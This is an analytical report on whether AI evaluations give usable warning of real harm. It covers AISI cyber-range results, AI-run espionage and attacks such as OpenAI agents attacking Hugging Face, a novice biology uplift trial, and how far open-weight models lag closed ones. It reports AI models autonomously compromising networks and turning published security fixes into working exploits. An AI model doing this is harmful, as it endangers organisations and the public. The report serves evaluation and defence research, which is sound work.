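### Cyberattacks before and after the test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. It uses short tasks that each need one skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level short tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates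 a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

In November 2025, five months before the range result, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI had done most of the hacking. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that wants the US to speed up its use of AI in cyber operations, treats the campaign in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) as the point where AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking.

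Other events came after the range result. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers had found that someone had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, and Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) linked it to AI. The table shows the number of months from two possible warning dates.

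| Event | Months after April 2025, the earliest date for an expert-level success | Months after April 2026, when a model first finished the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic reports espionage campaign, November 2025 | 7 | −5 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | 15 | 3 |
| Researchers report attack on Taiwan's government, August 2026 | 16 | 4 |
| Wave of vulnerability disclosures, October 2026 | 18 | 6 |

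The espionage could come before the range result partly because people helped. An attempt at the range counts as complete only if the model gets through every step alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. It would finish all of them only about 3% of the time. If a person helped whenever the model failed, the attack would succeed, and the person would be needed for only about three steps on average.

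Attackers can also pick weak targets and try many of them. If breaking into a poorly protected organisation takes only ten steps, the same model would succeed 35% of the time without help, so an attacker who tried 30 such organisations would get into about ten. A spy also only has to reach the documents worth stealing, whereas the range requires control of the whole network.

In other ways the range was easier than a real attack, because it had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that passes may therefore still fail against a well-defended company, and failing the range doesn't show that a model is harmless.

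Not all of the events after April 2026 depend on the ability Mythos showed. If the agents used against Taiwan ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, they were probably weaker than Mythos. The best open-weight model AISI had tested by July got about as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

### Trends and missed forecasts

AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends.

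Mythos finished the range in April 2026, far earlier than a forecast based on these trends would have predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 20 hours from there takes 6.2 doublings, which gives late 2029 at the slower rate and early 2028 at the faster one.

The comparison makes the trend look less accurate than it is. Mythos finished the range in 30% of attempts, not 80%, and could use up to 100 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million on the short tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was also not the best model at hacking when it came out. But even starting from a model with four times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the faster projection would still give a date in 2027. AISI cautions that its data don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The short tasks also no longer measure the best models well, since Mythos completed all six of the longest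 ones every time.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them.

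In this test, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network. The test is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. An attacker would also have to avoid or outpace a security team, as AISI acknowledges in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. However, the models could do better with a person guiding them or a larger budget; a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168.

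Building and running a test also reduces warning time. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been available to some customers for about three months when AISI published the result. AISI often tests models before their release, so the government may learn of a danger sooner, but a hospital or a bank usually has to wait for publication.

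### A biology trial with novices

In biology, the worry is that AI could give untrained people the skills to make something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

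Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial is strong evidence against the 27% figure, but it can't rule out the expected ratio between the two rates, 2.25, which lies inside the interval. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group.

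The researchers combined results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, which suggests AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

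A null result like this one could mean that AI had no effect, that its effect was too small for the trial to detect, or that the effect had not yet appeared. Some participants with AI might have finished the core tasks in another two months, which would fit their faster progress through the early steps. But the participants with AI thought it was less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

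Following participants for longer with the same models would show whether the effect was only delayed. Repeating the trial with newer models wouldn't show this, because a better model could help novices immediately even if the old one would never have helped them much.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for its last 15 days. When the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, OpenAI's o3, another model in the trial, was ten months old. On Epoch AI's capability index, o3 scores 147.3 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two weeks before the paper, scores 155.9. The index doesn't measure how much models help with laboratory work, but models had clearly improved a good deal by the time the paper came out, so its result was already a poor guide to the newest ones.

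### How soon anyone can download the capability

A developer can limit who uses a closed model, monitor its users and withdraw their access, but it can't do this with an open-weight model once people have copies. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones therefore limits how long access controls can keep a capability from the public.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed models in general capability by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Under this rule, an open model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. Requiring a higher score lengthens the delay to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the capability index, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year,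 so four months is probably near the low end.

AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese developer Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from February on short tasks and a closed model from November 2025 on a cyber range. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry reached a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The delay varies across capabilities, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) give a range of three to twelve months in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

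If AISI's range applies to GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models will match its hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. A defender who first heard of the danger on 1 December would have one to four months to prepare.

The delay could be longer this time, because GPT-6 Astra was a large advance. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model about to become open-weight, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. A November test by the company Vals is evidence against a longer delay. An open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the hacking tasks, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. But the models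 in that test were following multi-step instructions, which is easier than finding a way in without instructions.

The delay also does not apply to misuse of closed models. The spies in the 2025 campaign used Anthropic's own model, so they did not have to wait for an open one. The delay excludes models that developers keep to themselves, so the lead over open-weight models may be longer than public releases suggest. Open-weight developers can hold models back too. In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

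Price affects how widely people can use a capability. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Low prices also help defenders, who can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems.

Finding a security flaw early helps only if users install the fix in time. A report in Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders who are several months ahead of attackers gain much less from that lead if publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is.

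### What a usable warning would require

Warning time is the time from when people who can act learn that a model has crossed a threshold to when the event happens. It is useful only if it gives them long enough to respond. To estimate it, researchers would have to set the threshold before the event. If they chose one after the 2025 espionage campaign, they could report seven months' warning by picking the expert-level tasks, or conclude that the tests were five months late by picking the range.

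"The first model to finish the range" is also a loose threshold, because it depends on how often evaluators try. A model with a 5% chance of finishing on each attempt has about a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten. A better rule might require success in at least 10 of 20 attempts, with a fixed token budget and the safeguards switched off. It should also specify whether the model is closed or open-weight, because that affects who can use the capability.

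The event needs an equally clear definition. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. If such attacks are now frequent, one will soon follow any test result, even a result with no predictive value. A useful definition would set minimums for the damage caused and the share of the work done by AI. It would also need to use the date of the attack rather than the disclosure date, since companies disclosed the 2026 incidents days to months afterwards. Casper and Mindermann recommend shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which would make attack dates easier to collect.

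How well tests appear to predict real-world harm depends on which events are counted. Casper and Mindermann report that new models increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Lambert says the October vulnerability disclosures strained the people who respond to attacks, but he also sees their effort as a sign that the system is working. Counting each disclosure as harm would make the tests look like excellent predictors of harm, even if defenders fixed every flaw in time.

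A record of false alarms is the hardest part to obtain. In forecasts written down beforehand, AISI expected too little of the models on Zero Energy, while experts expected too much of them in the biology trial. Anyone who remembers only the hacking result will think evaluators are always too slow to raise the alarm.

If a test leads banks to repair their networks and no serious attack follows, the warning can look like a false alarm even if the repairs prevented an attack. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing organisations that acted on the warning with similar ones that did not.

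Suppose that eight of ten alarms were followed by a serious attack within a year. If 80% of all years contain such an attack, the alarms add no information. Even where attacks are rarer, ten alarms are too few for a precise estimate. If eight are correct, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%.
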